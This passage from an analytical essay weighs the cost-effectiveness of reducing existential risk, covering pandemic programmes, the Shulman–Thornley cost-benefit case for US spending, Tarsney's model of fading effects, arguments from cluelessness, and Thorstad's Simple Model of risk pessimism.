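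The table gives their results. In the last column, they discount benefits by 5% for each year of delay, which removes nearly all the value of distant generations.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction in a century | Cost per life-year, with future generations | Cost per life-year, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Virus research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million |
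| Past attacks and wars | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

If future generations are included, the programme looks cheap on every estimate of the risk, though Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many of these costs rise steeply once other dangers are taken into account. With discounting, it meets the $100,000 standard only on the survey's estimate, which is the least rigorous of the three. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that ordinary healthcare is the better purchase on their more conservative models. They add that preventing extinction is still a better purchase than preventing small biological attacks. That is an easy test to pass, because the same programme would cost at least $25 million per life-year if its only benefit were to prevent attacks that kill up to ten people.

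The cost per life-year depends as much on the assumed 1% reduction as on the estimate of the risk. If the programme cut the risk by 0.1% of its level instead, the discounted cost on the survey estimate would be $13,000 to $520,000 per life-year, and at 0.01% it would be at least $130,000. Nobody has evidence that would show which reduction to expect. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves want more research before anyone spends large sums on the basis of such unreliable estimates.

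Greaves and MacAskill used the same programme in their argument and, according to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper, estimated that it would lower the risk of extinction within a century by about 1 in 2.2 million. With *N* at 10²⁴, that saves around 200 million lives per $100. If we count only the eight billion people alive now, it saves about 3,600 lives for $250 billion, or nearly $70 million per life, and no government would pay that much. This leaves out the people the programme would save from ordinary pandemics, where the World Bank's 20% applies. On ordinary terms, saving those people is probably the best reason to fund it, and any cut in extinction risk is an additional benefit.

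### What the United States should pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley ask how much the US government should spend to make a global catastrophe less likely over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, which includes events that fall short of extinction.

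They take their risks from the philosopher Toby Ord. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10% from artificial intelligence and 3% from engineered pandemics. Elsewhere he gave a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17% in a century, or 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so a catastrophe that killed at least five billion would kill at least five in nine. The average American's risk of dying this way within ten years is therefore about 1%, which is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

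No global catastrophe by this definition has ever happened, so Shulman and Thornley base their estimates on statistical models, trends in technology, and near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. They regard the AI estimate as the most speculative. They count every full-scale nuclear war as a global catastrophe, although some would presumably kill fewer than five billion people. But they leave out pandemics that kill billions without permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

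Their package includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and a system to monitor waste water for new pathogens. It would also take American missiles off hair-trigger alert, keep AI out of nuclear command, and fund research on AI safety and governance. They project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and assume that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

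To put a price on this, they use the value of a statistical life, which agencies derive from what people will pay for small improvements in safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure is $11.8 million, and Shulman and Thornley use the bottom of its range, $7 million. The calculation then runs:

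1. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a global catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
2. Among 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays everything at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces this to $646 billion.

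The package's benefit is about 1.6 times its cost. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 79% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2023, so the package is worth $510 billion to them alone and would pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations did not matter.

The figures for population and the value of a statistical life come from official data, but the 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's own judgement. They ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and say the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies their claim, but it isn't evidence that the package would work. They think 0.5 points is a more reasonable estimate. The table shows how the result changes with the size of the effect. The favourable case uses the Department's main figure of $11.8 million for the value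 of a statistical life and a discount rate of 3%.

| Fall in the risk over a decade | Benefit per dollar, cautious case | Benefit per dollar, favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | $8.10 | $20 |
| 0.1 points | $1.60 | $4.00 |
| 0.01 points | $0.16 | $0.40 |
| 0.001 points | $0.016 | $0.04 |

The package breaks even if its effect is about 0.06 points in the cautious case and 0.025 in the favourable one. If the effect is 0.01 points rather than 0.1, the package costs more than it returns even in the favourable case. If the effect is 0.001 points, the government recovers at most four cents on the dollar.

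The effect also depends on the size of the initial risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points from 1.85% means preventing about one global catastrophe in eighteen, which sounds modest for $400 billion. If the true risk were a tenth as large, the same package would have to prevent more than half of all such catastrophes to achieve the same cut. Somebody who thinks Ord's estimates are far too high can therefore reject the 0.1-point estimate without being pessimistic about vaccines or arms control.

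### Averages, margins and smaller countries

In comments on the chapter, Ord argued that a cost-benefit test should apply to each part of a package, because some parts will do more per dollar than others. If the average only just passes, the weaker parts probably fail, so a government following the test would buy a smaller package. Ord also observed that Britain has about a fifth of America's population and that its government values a life about a fifth as highly. The same package would then be worth about a twenty-fifth as much to Britain. To justify Britain paying for all of it alone, the package would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points, out of a total of 1.85.

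Shulman and Thornley reply that their main calculation is deliberately cautious and leaves out the benefit of preventing smaller disasters. They think each part of the package might well pass a cost-benefit test under more reasonable assumptions. Countries could also share the cost. Ord grants this but points out that international agreements are notoriously hard to reach, even when every party would gain. A cost-benefit case that needs such an agreement also assumes that we can bring one about.

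The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck give another reason to assess dangers together. They argue that conventional analysis can fail when it considers catastrophes one at a time, because each one affects which other risks are worth taking. Shulman and Thornley do assess three dangers together, but they use a fixed price for each life saved, which suits small changes in familiar risks better than the loss of most of humanity.

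A sceptic may wonder why governments have not already bought measures that are such good value. One explanation is psychological. *Thinking about the indeterminate*, a review of Posner's book in Issues in Science and Technology, reports his view that people find it hard to take a danger seriously when there is no historical record of how often it happens. Shulman and Thornley add that a safer world is in nearly everyone's interest, but whoever works for it bears much of the cost and gets a tiny share of the benefit. Politicians gain little from preventing something that voters never expected. These explanations are plausible, so low spending is not good evidence that the measures are useless. Whether they work has to be judged from the record of past efforts.

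### What longtermism adds

If concern for present people already justifies the package, concern for future generations may seem to add little. Shulman and Thornley more or less accept this for government policy. They want longtermists to campaign for whatever passes a cost-benefit test. They reject a policy that treats the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad, because it could require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk and no democratic government could sustain it for long. Ord answers that caring about the future doesn't commit anyone to such a policy, since a longtermist can also accept limits on what a government may demand of its citizens.

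Shulman and Thornley still find a use for longtermism. Refuges in which a small group could survive a disaster and rebuild civilisation would save few people now alive, so they do badly on the usual cost-benefit test. But citizens may be willing to pay for them on moral grounds, and Shulman and Thornley would count that willingness as a benefit. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists can try to persuade people to pay more.

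They also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the most ambitious longtermist policy. They argue that the best measures already pass a cost-benefit test, and that further spending has steeply diminishing returns, partly because each measure leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease infects more than a thousand people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If a monitoring system has already halved the second chance, the same research reduces the total by only a quarter of a point.

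This is plausible, but they give no estimate of how much risk either policy would remove. Diminishing returns would also make Ord's objection more serious, because the last dollars of the $400 billion would lower the risk by much less than the average dollar would.

### Worth doing and best

In the cautious case, Shulman and Thornley's package breaks even if each $100 lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1.5 × 10⁻¹³. With *N* at 10²⁴, Greaves and MacAskill need a reduction of only 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ per $100 to match bednets. The first figure is about six trillion times larger, though the comparison is loose because the two figures concern different catastrophes and rest on different prices for a life. People who defend risk reduction on ordinary terms, without relying on a vast future, must therefore claim a much larger effect, which is easier to test, at least in principle, and easier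 to refute.

The argument on ordinary terms also supports a more limited conclusion, that government funding of the package is better than leaving the money with taxpayers. If the package has a 0.1% chance of preventing five billion deaths, it saves five million lives in expectation, at $80,000 each. That is far less than the $7 million that American agencies will pay to save a life, but about twenty times what it costs to save one with bednets. To match bednets on present lives alone, the package would have to lower the risk by two percentage points, which is more than the whole 1.85% that Shulman and Thornley started with. Some parts of the package may do much better than the average. But anyone who claims that the whole package is the best use of $400 billion has to count future generations again, and so needs an estimate of *N*.

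## The view that we cannot predictably lower the risk

People who defend work on existential risk disagree about the size of Δp, but they all assume that it is positive. Some critics argue that this assumption is unjustified because we understand the effects of our actions too poorly to say whether any of them lowers existential risk on balance.

Critics doubt that we can predictably lower the risk of extinction for people who may live thousands of years from now. A rich Athenian in 400 BC who wanted to protect the people of the twenty-first century would have faced the same problem. She could not have foreseen the printing press, the industrial revolution or the computer, so she would not have known which dangers we face. She might have founded a school of natural philosophy, thinking that knowledge makes people safer. The study of nature has since led to vaccines and to telescopes that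 can find asteroids, but also to nuclear weapons and to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous. Even in hindsight, it is hard to say whether her school would have lowered our risk or raised it.

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, finds the same worry in the philosopher G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that no rational person would be guided by forecasts reaching beyond a few centuries. Tarsney separates two versions of it. The first is that nothing we could do would improve the far future much, even if we knew the true chances of every outcome. The second is that useful actions exist but we can't identify them. He finds the second far more plausible, so if we can't lower the risk, the likely reason is ignorance. Someone who knew the true chances could write instructions for the world's most important people, and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions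 to persuade them to follow the instructions.

Ignorance could defeat the argument in several ways. The effects of our actions may fade before they reach most future people, or they may last but be impossible to forecast. We may also be unable to say whether an action raises or lowers the risk. Critics often fail to distinguish these claims, but a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### Effects that fade

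Tarsney built a model to find how quickly effects would have to fade for the far future to stop mattering. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would add about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is to fund work on existential risk, such as research on new pathogens, in the hope that humanity survives the next thousand years when it otherwise would not have.

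If the research succeeds, the benefit lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant whether humanity got through the first thousand years. For example, humanity might die out in the year 5000 anyway. Or, if humanity had died out earlier, another intelligent species might have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and built a civilisation.

If humanity never settles other star systems, the expected gain from the research is approximately

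*p* × *v* / *r*.

Here *p* is the increase in the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *r* is the expected number of nullifying events per year. The formula comes from adding up *v* × e⁻ʳᵗ over all future years, where e⁻ʳᵗ is the probability that no nullifying event has happened by year *t*.

Tarsney sets *v* at six billion years of healthy life per year. To estimate *p*, he supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about 20,000 of the 10¹⁶ hours of work in that effort, so its share of that increase is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. The research is then worth 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year that its effect lasts. To match the health programmes, the effect would have to last about 83 million years on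 average.

The result changes if humanity spreads to other stars. Tarsney assumes that settlement begins in a thousand years and expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and that an average star supports 300 million people. The number of settled stars then grows roughly with the cube of time. Over much of the range, a tenfold fall in *r* makes the research about 10,000 times as valuable. The table gives the value of the research as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

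| Average time between nullifying events | If humanity stays on Earth | If humanity settles other stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

If humans settle space, the research has the higher expected value as long as nullifying events come less often than about once in 7,400 years. Tarsney thinks such a low rate is plausible but not obvious. He also stresses that his other figures are cautious. If *p* were 10⁻¹⁰ and the solar system held a hundred times as much value as today, the research would have the higher expected value even without settlement, as long as nullifying events came less often than about once in 170 years.

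Uncertainty further strengthens the case for the research. Suppose we think settlement has a one in a thousand chance of happening and, if it does, there is a one in a thousand chance that the civilisation will be so stable that nullifying events are a million years apart. Those two guesses alone make the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. Tarsney concludes that the argument survives the worry that the research's effects will fade, though perhaps only for people who will act on very small probabilities of enormous gains.

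But Tarsney assumes that we can predictably lower the risk. He notes that *p* can be negative, then sets this aside on the ground that nobody would consider the research unless she thought it would help. He also assumes that sceptics are not mainly worried about harmful side effects. And when he divides one percentage point among 10¹⁶ hours of work, he assumes that an average hour does some good. If an average hour raised the risk as much as it lowered it, *p* would be zero, and it wouldn't matter how long any effect lasted.

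Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, looks in economic history for evidence that the effects of events fade over time. American bombing devastated parts of Japan and Vietnam, but economists found no significant difference in population, poverty or consumption between the worst-hit districts and others half a century later. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Only a few events seem to have had effects that lasted centuries. The African slave trade, for example, may have reduced trust and prosperity in the regions it hit hardest. But many of these findings are disputed, and in most cases the short-term effects were about as important as the lasting ones.

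Thorstad infers that for most actions, the probability of a lasting effect falls faster than the size of the effect grows. If an action's long-term effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of ten lives, the action would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than fifty. Outcomes involving trillions of lives would be so improbable that they would add almost nothing to the expected value.

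This is good evidence against the idea that most decisions depend on the far future, but it is less relevant to human extinction. Hiroshima recovered because survivors elsewhere could rebuild it. Thorstad accepts that humanity could last a very long time and treats the search for large asteroids as a possible exception to his argument. Even that exception depends heavily on *N*, the number of future lives. He says the original survey cost about $7 per expected life on his lowest estimate of *N*, 10¹³, but the figures he lists imply about $42,000. *N* would have to be around 10¹⁴ or more for the survey to compete with ordinary charities that save a life for several thousand dollars.

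### Effects nobody can forecast

An action can have lasting effects that no one can predict. Rome's destruction of Carthage plainly changed the course of Western history, but Thorstad thinks it is very difficult to say, even today, whether it changed it for the better. He expects the possible long-term benefits and harms of most actions to largely cancel out, because we have so little evidence about either.

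The record of forecasting gives this view some support. According to Tarsney, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance within about five years, though it stayed above it. Thorstad reports mixed results for forecasts of 20 to 30 years. Neither knows of any systematic test of social or political forecasts over a century or more, and few professional forecasters are willing to make such long-range forecasts. Predicting an action's total effect also involves more factors than predicting its direct effect. One can estimate how many malaria deaths a delivery of bednets will prevent, but the nets' total effect depends on population, economic growth and how governments respond.

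Thorstad uses a simple statistical model to show how weak evidence should affect our expectations. Suppose we start with no idea whether a programme helps, so that we expect an effect of zero, and a study then predicts that it will lower the risk by one in a million. The more error we expect in such studies, the less we should move. The rule is

expected effect = predicted effect / (1 + *e*² / *s*²),

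where *e* is the typical size of the study's error and *s* is the typical size of the effects we thought possible beforehand. If *e* is ten times *s*, we should expect about one hundredth of the predicted effect, a fall in risk of one in 100 million.

That is a severe discount, but the expected value is still positive. With *N* at 10¹⁶, lowering the risk by one in 100 million is still worth 100 million lives. So the difficulty of forecasting cannot defeat the argument by weakening the evidence alone. Schwitzgebel accepts this in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, where he says that if we could give an action a 50.1% chance of doing good in the very long run and a 49.9% chance of doing harm, the enormous stakes would give longtermists some basis for their argument.

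Schwitzgebel tries to deny them one by looking a billion years ahead. Suppose someone gives $100,000 in the hope that a trillion more people will have good lives after that time. The donation must set off a chain of events, each dependent on the one before, and no later event may break the chain or make the donation unnecessary. If the chain has a 50% chance of breaking each century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10 to the power of a million. Schwitzgebel also tries a much more generous assumption, that humanity reaches a safe and lasting state and the chain then has only a 1% chance of breaking every million years. The chain still has only a 0.004% chance of lasting the billion years.

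Schwitzgebel has another argument for people who think the universe may last forever. If every act has endless good and bad effects, its total value is an infinite good plus an infinite bad, which is undefined. Even a 0.1% chance of such a universe leaves the act's expected value undefined. But as Schwitzgebel points out, giving a million dollars to charity would then have no better expected value than burning down a neighbour's house. This is a problem for anyone who adds up effects without a time limit, and it gives no special reason to doubt that we can lower existential risk.

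His argument about long chains does bear on the size of *N*. Schwitzgebel thinks we should ignore effects beyond some unspecified point between a thousand and a billion years from now. With ten billion people born each century, a limit of a million years puts *N* at 10¹⁴, and a limit of 10,000 years puts it at 10¹². At either value, completing the search for the largest asteroids does far less good than bednets. But if Greaves and MacAskill's guess about artificial intelligence is right, and every $100 spent lowers the risk by one in a trillion, that spending would save one life per $100 even with *N* at 10¹², or forty times as many as bednets. Ignoring the far future therefore still leaves a strong case for any programme with a large enough Δp. Schwitzgebel seems to agree, since he supports much of what longtermists recommend for its likely benefits over the next thousand years.

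### When even the sign is unknown

*Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (James Lenman, 2000) describes a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman. Many generations later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Even small acts change who is born later, so the effects we can foresee are only a tiny part of the total. Lenman argued that we can therefore learn very little from these effects about whether an act does more good than harm overall.

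Hilary Greaves (2016) answered part of this objection in *Cluelessness*. A bandit deciding whether to spare a woman has no more reason to expect a tyrant among her descendants than among the people who would be born if he killed her. The unforeseeable effects point equally in both directions, so they cancel when we calculate expected value. Greaves called this simple cluelessness. In complex cluelessness, we have specific reasons to expect lasting benefits and others to expect lasting harm, and we can't tell how they weigh against each other, so we can't assume they cancel.

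Work on existential risk often looks like the complex kind. Suppose a $1 million programme collects dangerous viruses so that scientists can design vaccines in advance. It may shorten the next pandemic, but it also creates new places from which a virus could escape and teaches more people how to handle one. These considerations differ in kind, and we have no formula for weighing them against each other.

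Philosophers often represent this state of mind with imprecise probabilities. A person gives each outcome a range of probabilities instead of just one, because the evidence doesn't single out any point in the range. Suppose that after studying the virus programme we can say only that Δp lies between −10⁻⁶ and +10⁻⁶, and we have no grounds for preferring the middle of that range. The same $1 million would buy bednets that save about 250 people. For simplicity, assume the nets have no effect on existential risk.

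| *w* × *N* | Expected lives saved by the virus programme | Comparison with 250 lives from bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁸ | −100 to +100 | bednets are better throughout the range |
| 10⁹ | −1,000 to +1,000 | no verdict |
| 10¹⁶ | −10 billion to +10 billion | no verdict |
| 10²⁴ | −10¹⁸ to +10¹⁸ | no verdict |

If *w* × *N* is below 250 million, bednets are better whatever the true Δp. Above that, the programme is better on some of the admissible probabilities and worse on others. Raising *N* multiplies both ends of the range, which makes the comparison harder to settle. It also makes the sign of Δp more important, although the appeal to a vast future was supposed to make the exact size of Δp unimportant.

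This differs from knowing that the programme's expected effect is zero. If Δp were exactly zero, a programme that also saved 251 present lives would be better than the nets. With *N* at 10²⁴ and the range above, we could not say which was better even if the programme also saved a million present lives.

We could reach a verdict if further evidence moved the whole range above zero. If we learned that Δp lay between +10⁻⁹ and +10⁻⁶, then with *w* × *N* at 10¹⁶ the programme would save at least ten million lives in expectation. Once we know the sign of Δp, a large *N* is enough to settle the comparison, even if the size of Δp is uncertain by a factor of a thousand.

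When we can't say which option is better, what we should do depends on our rule for choosing. Andreas Mogensen (2021), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, considers a permissive rule on which an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better on every admissible probability. By that rule we may fund either the virus programme or the nets. Mogensen argues that the same reasoning casts doubt on rankings of ordinary charities, because saving lives from malaria also has vast long-run effects that are hard to predict. On his view, a donor who cares about all those effects may lack a compelling reason to prefer bednets to a charity that grants the wishes of sick children.

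So the objection favours short-term charity only if we may leave the nets' distant effects out of the comparison. Critics need to explain why we may leave out those effects but not the programme's.

### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Using the range of −10⁻⁶ to +10⁻⁶ assumes that we know what could happen. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in essays published in 2025 that unawareness makes the problem worse. Many possible outcomes of our actions have never occurred to us, and we can describe others only so vaguely that we can't say how good or bad they would be. The Athenian had no idea of nuclear weapons, so she could not have given nuclear war any probability, even a low one.

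A defender can group together all the outcomes nobody has thought of and assume that, overall, they favour neither option. That assumption is reasonable for a choice between two brands of soap, but less convincing for a choice between a large research programme and doing nothing, because research creates new possibilities and some of them will matter. If *N* is vast, even a slight imbalance among the unknown outcomes would determine which option comes out ahead. DiGiovanni concludes that the expected values of the options are too indeterminate to guide people who want to do the most good impartially over the whole future.

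Thorstad discusses options that we are unaware of. He suggests that there may be seventeen children somewhere in the world whose treatment for blindness, each on the right day, would greatly improve humanity's future. A donor with $5,000 could in principle pay for the treatments. But no donor knows of this option, and no feasible calculation would find it, so it gives donors no reason to act differently. The same is true of an unknown action that would lower existential risk.

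### Whether the reasons really balance

Critics sometimes make the two sides look balanced too easily. Schwitzgebel offers an argument, which he does not endorse, for starting a nuclear war now. Suppose the war has a 5% chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into being more careful, so that existential risk falls from 2% to 1.9% per century for 10,000 years. Humanity's chance of surviving those 10,000 years is then 14.0% with the war, compared with 13.3% without it. He says that stories like this are no less plausible than the ones longtermists tell about the distant future.

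But on these figures, the war does more good than harm only if the survivors stay more careful for about 5,000 years. If they stop being careful after a thousand years, humanity's chance of surviving the whole period falls to 12.7%, and the war has done harm. Thorstad's evidence from economic history suggests that even enormous shocks often leave few traces after fifty years. Someone who thinks that effects fade quickly therefore has a reason to reject Schwitzgebel's argument for war, because the deaths come at once and the benefit takes millennia.

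We do seem to know whether some large effects would be good or bad. Schwitzgebel himself accepts that a nuclear war would probably be bad over a thousand years. If a war would raise the risk, then preventing one lowers it, unless the means of prevention do comparable harm. Whether they do may be hard to check, but it depends on the particular policies and the people likely to respond to them, so it can't be settled by a general argument that nobody can know anything about the future.

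### Extinction cannot be undone

Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), who defend longtermism in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, answer the Athenian example by comparing human extinction to the hole on a windy putting green. Nobody can predict where the ball will roll on the green, but once it drops into the hole, it stays there. If we can lower the chance of extinction, we can improve the distant future without forecasting anything else about it.

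If the Athenian had discovered and averted a danger that threatened to kill all of humanity in her own lifetime, she would have helped everyone born since then, even though she knew nothing about printing or computers. Her mistake in the original example was to work on the dangers of a century she couldn't imagine. We can work on dangers that already exist or may arrive within a few decades, which requires forecasting only that far ahead.

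The reply is right about this, which makes the comparison with ancient Greece much weaker, but it needs two qualifications. First, extinction may not be permanent over the timescales Tarsney considers, because another intelligent species might replace us. He thinks the yearly chance of this happening on Earth plausibly exceeds 1.2 in 100 million, which is enough on its own to make the research worse than the health programmes in his cautious model without settlement. Second, preventing extinction once secures a long future only if no later catastrophe cancels the gain.

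The case also assumes that survival is worth having. Schwitzgebel imagines that humanity is bound to destroy itself within 10,000 years and ruin the planet for dolphins and other animals. With the values he assigns, Earth would contain about twice as much good over the next billion years if humanity died out peacefully now instead. Tarsney raises the more general worry that civilisations may drift between good and bad conditions, so that the expected value of their survival is close to zero. He adds that the good and the bad would have to match almost exactly, which seems an unlikely coincidence. But the worry remains even without an exact match if we are too unsure of the balance to tell whether it is positive or negative.

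Even without these doubts, the reply does not answer the most important part of the objection. We no longer have to predict the year 3000, but we still have to know an action's net effect on the risk this century. Suppose we are confident that the virus programme's vaccines would lower that risk by between one and three in a million. We also think that accidents and the spread of dangerous skills would raise it by between zero and four in a million. The net effect could then be anything from a fall of three in a million to a rise of three in a million. All the uncertainty in this example is about what laboratories, governments and terrorists will do in the next few decades, rather than about the far future.

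Forecasting a few decades ahead is much easier than forecasting a billion years ahead, but how well we can do it depends on the danger. Astronomers can calculate orbits a century ahead, and looking for asteroids does not make an impact more likely. The main reason to doubt that work on asteroids lowers the risk is that deflection technology could be misused. Thorstad finds the asteroid survey largely free of the problems he sees in other efforts. Engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence are harder to forecast because they depend on human choices and fast-changing technology, and we have no comparable record to learn from. He also argues that attempts to make them safer can backfire. Yet in a talk about the paper, Thorstad said that longtermism probably does apply to philanthropists who are free to support any cause today. His doubts are mainly about how far it applies beyond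 them.

### Broad measures

Another reply is that we can work on things that help against many dangers at once, such as international cooperation or better decision-making. We can do this without knowing whether the next threat will be a virus, a war or a machine. Even an ancient Athenian, who could not have stockpiled vaccines for us, could have encouraged habits of reasoning and the peaceful settlement of disputes.

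Broad measures need less knowledge about which danger will come, but more about how their many effects combine. A vaccine stockpile affects existential risk mainly through one kind of disaster, which we can study. Better education affects science, wealth, politics and war, and some of these raise the risk. The Athenian's school was a broad measure, and we struggle to assess it because its list of consequences is so long. For the same reason, Greaves and Tarsney could not say whether faster economic growth would make humanity safer.

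Cooperation may do better than education by this test, since few catastrophes seem to become more likely when governments trust each other. But governments might also cooperate to develop a dangerous technology faster, or to entrench a regime that nobody can remove. A broad measure is a good choice when its main effects all reduce risk. Breadth alone doesn't ensure that they do, but we can often judge whether they will over a few decades.

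### Greaves and MacAskill on cluelessness

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill divide cluelessness into five worries: simple cluelessness, awareness that we have overlooked possibilities, arbitrary probabilities, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to ambiguity. The division is useful because these worries threaten the argument to very different degrees.

Simple cluelessness is the easiest to answer. Greaves and MacAskill define their thesis in terms of an option's value given the information available when we choose, and unforeseeable effects that are equally likely to be good or bad do not change that value. Arbitrariness is more troubling. A donor who settles on a Δp of 10⁻⁹ may admit that she could just as reasonably have chosen 10⁻¹⁰. If *N* is large enough, she would fund the programme either way. But if she could just as reasonably have chosen −10⁻⁹, her decision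 to fund it is arbitrary too.

Aversion to ambiguity is a preference for options whose probabilities we know. It seems to favour bednets, since we know fairly well how many lives they save. A defender of reducing existential risk can reply that a benevolent person should care about how the world turns out, rather than how sure she is that she made a difference. The probability of extinction is itself ambiguous, and buying bednets doesn't make it less so. A cautious person might therefore prefer a programme that would help most in the worlds where the danger is greatest. This reply is sound when we know the programme would lower the risk, but it doesn't support the virus programme, which might make the worst cases worse.

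Imprecision and unawareness are therefore the serious difficulties. Both leave open whether Δp is positive, and a larger estimate of *N* cannot settle this. A defender can avoid them by insisting that rational people always have precise probabilities, as Tarsney assumes in his model. Someone with a precise probability for every outcome always has an exact Δp, however little evidence supports it. But in the model of forecasting error, if her starting point is zero and her evidence is faint, that evidence determines the sign of her estimate, and with *N* at 10²⁴ the sign could determine how billions of dollars are spent. Many people would want a better reason for spending that much.

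Greaves and colleagues suggest that in the meantime we either pay for research into the long-run effects of various options or put the money in a fund until a good opportunity appears. They expect both our knowledge and the fund to grow. Thorstad thinks research can remove shallow ignorance, the sort that a few hours of reading would fix, but doubts that it can remove the deeper kind. He may be too pessimistic about the coming decades. Researchers can measure how often laboratories leak, how quickly vaccines arrive and whether governments keep their agreements, and each finding would narrow the range for the virus programme without requiring them to know what the world will be like in a million years.

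## The view that lowering the risk for one century gains little

Even if further research narrows the range and we find a programme that clearly lowers existential risk over the coming decades, how much good it does still depends on what happens in the centuries after that. Pulling a driver out of a burning car probably gives him decades of life, but pulling a soldier out of a burning tank in the middle of a battle may give him only an afternoon. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks humanity is in great danger should expect rescuing it to be more like rescuing the soldier.

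Thorstad considers two claims that people often hold together. The astronomical value thesis is that the best available options for reducing existential risk have astronomical value. Existential risk pessimism is the view that the risk this century is very high, which Thorstad sets at 20% for concreteness. Ord's estimate is one in six, and the median participant at the 2008 Oxford conference gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Thorstad argues that pessimism undermines the astronomical value thesis, though most people would expect it to support the thesis, since we usually do more about likely dangers than about unlikely ones. He judges options by their expected value and gives future people full weight, so his argument is meant to persuade people who already agree with Bostrom about ethics.

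### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model that Ord devised. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*. The risk of extinction is the same in every century, *r*. After extinction there is nothing more of value. (In Tarsney's model these letters stood for yearly quantities.)

Humanity collects the value of a century only if it survives to the end of it, so the future is worth

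*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If *r* is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. If *r* is 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later centuries as they were. If humanity gets through this century, it gains *v* and still has a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The action raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*, so it is worth

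*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% gains half a century's worth of value, and so does halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, the same proportional cut prevents more catastrophes, but humanity can expect less time before the next one, and the two effects cancel out. Even removing this century's risk completely gains no more than one century's worth of value.

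Pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk if we measure the cut in percentage points. A cut of *f* is then worth *f* × *v*/*r*, so removing a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.5 centuries when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.005 centuries when it is 20%. Which measure is right depends on how the cost of reducing risk varies with the level of risk. A very dangerous world probably offers cheaper ways to remove a percentage point than a fairly safe one does. If the cost per point is inversely proportional to the risk, pessimism neither strengthens nor weakens the case.

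In this model, the number of future lives, *N*, is the number of people who live in each century divided by the risk per century, *r*. With ten billion lives per century and a risk of 20%, *N* is 50 billion, far below the 10²⁴ that Greaves and MacAskill used. Spending $100 on the remaining asteroid search, which lowers the risk by 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, would then save about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ lives instead of about 300,000. Spending it on bednets would save nearly two million times as many people. For the search to match bednets, *r* would have to be about one in nine million, low enough for humanity to expect to last another 900 million years.

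Programmes with larger effects do much better on this calculation. Greaves and MacAskill guessed that carefully targeted work on artificial intelligence lowers the risk by one in a trillion per $100. With *N* at 50 billion, $100 would still save 0.05 lives, twice as many as if it were spent on bednets. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth a billion lives, and saving that many at the price of bednets would cost $4 trillion. Under the Simple Model, then, the tiniest reductions in risk do not outweigh everything else, but there is still a strong case for anything that lowers the risk appreciably at a reasonable price. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable at present levels of spending, and he sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream.

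### Three corrections to published estimates

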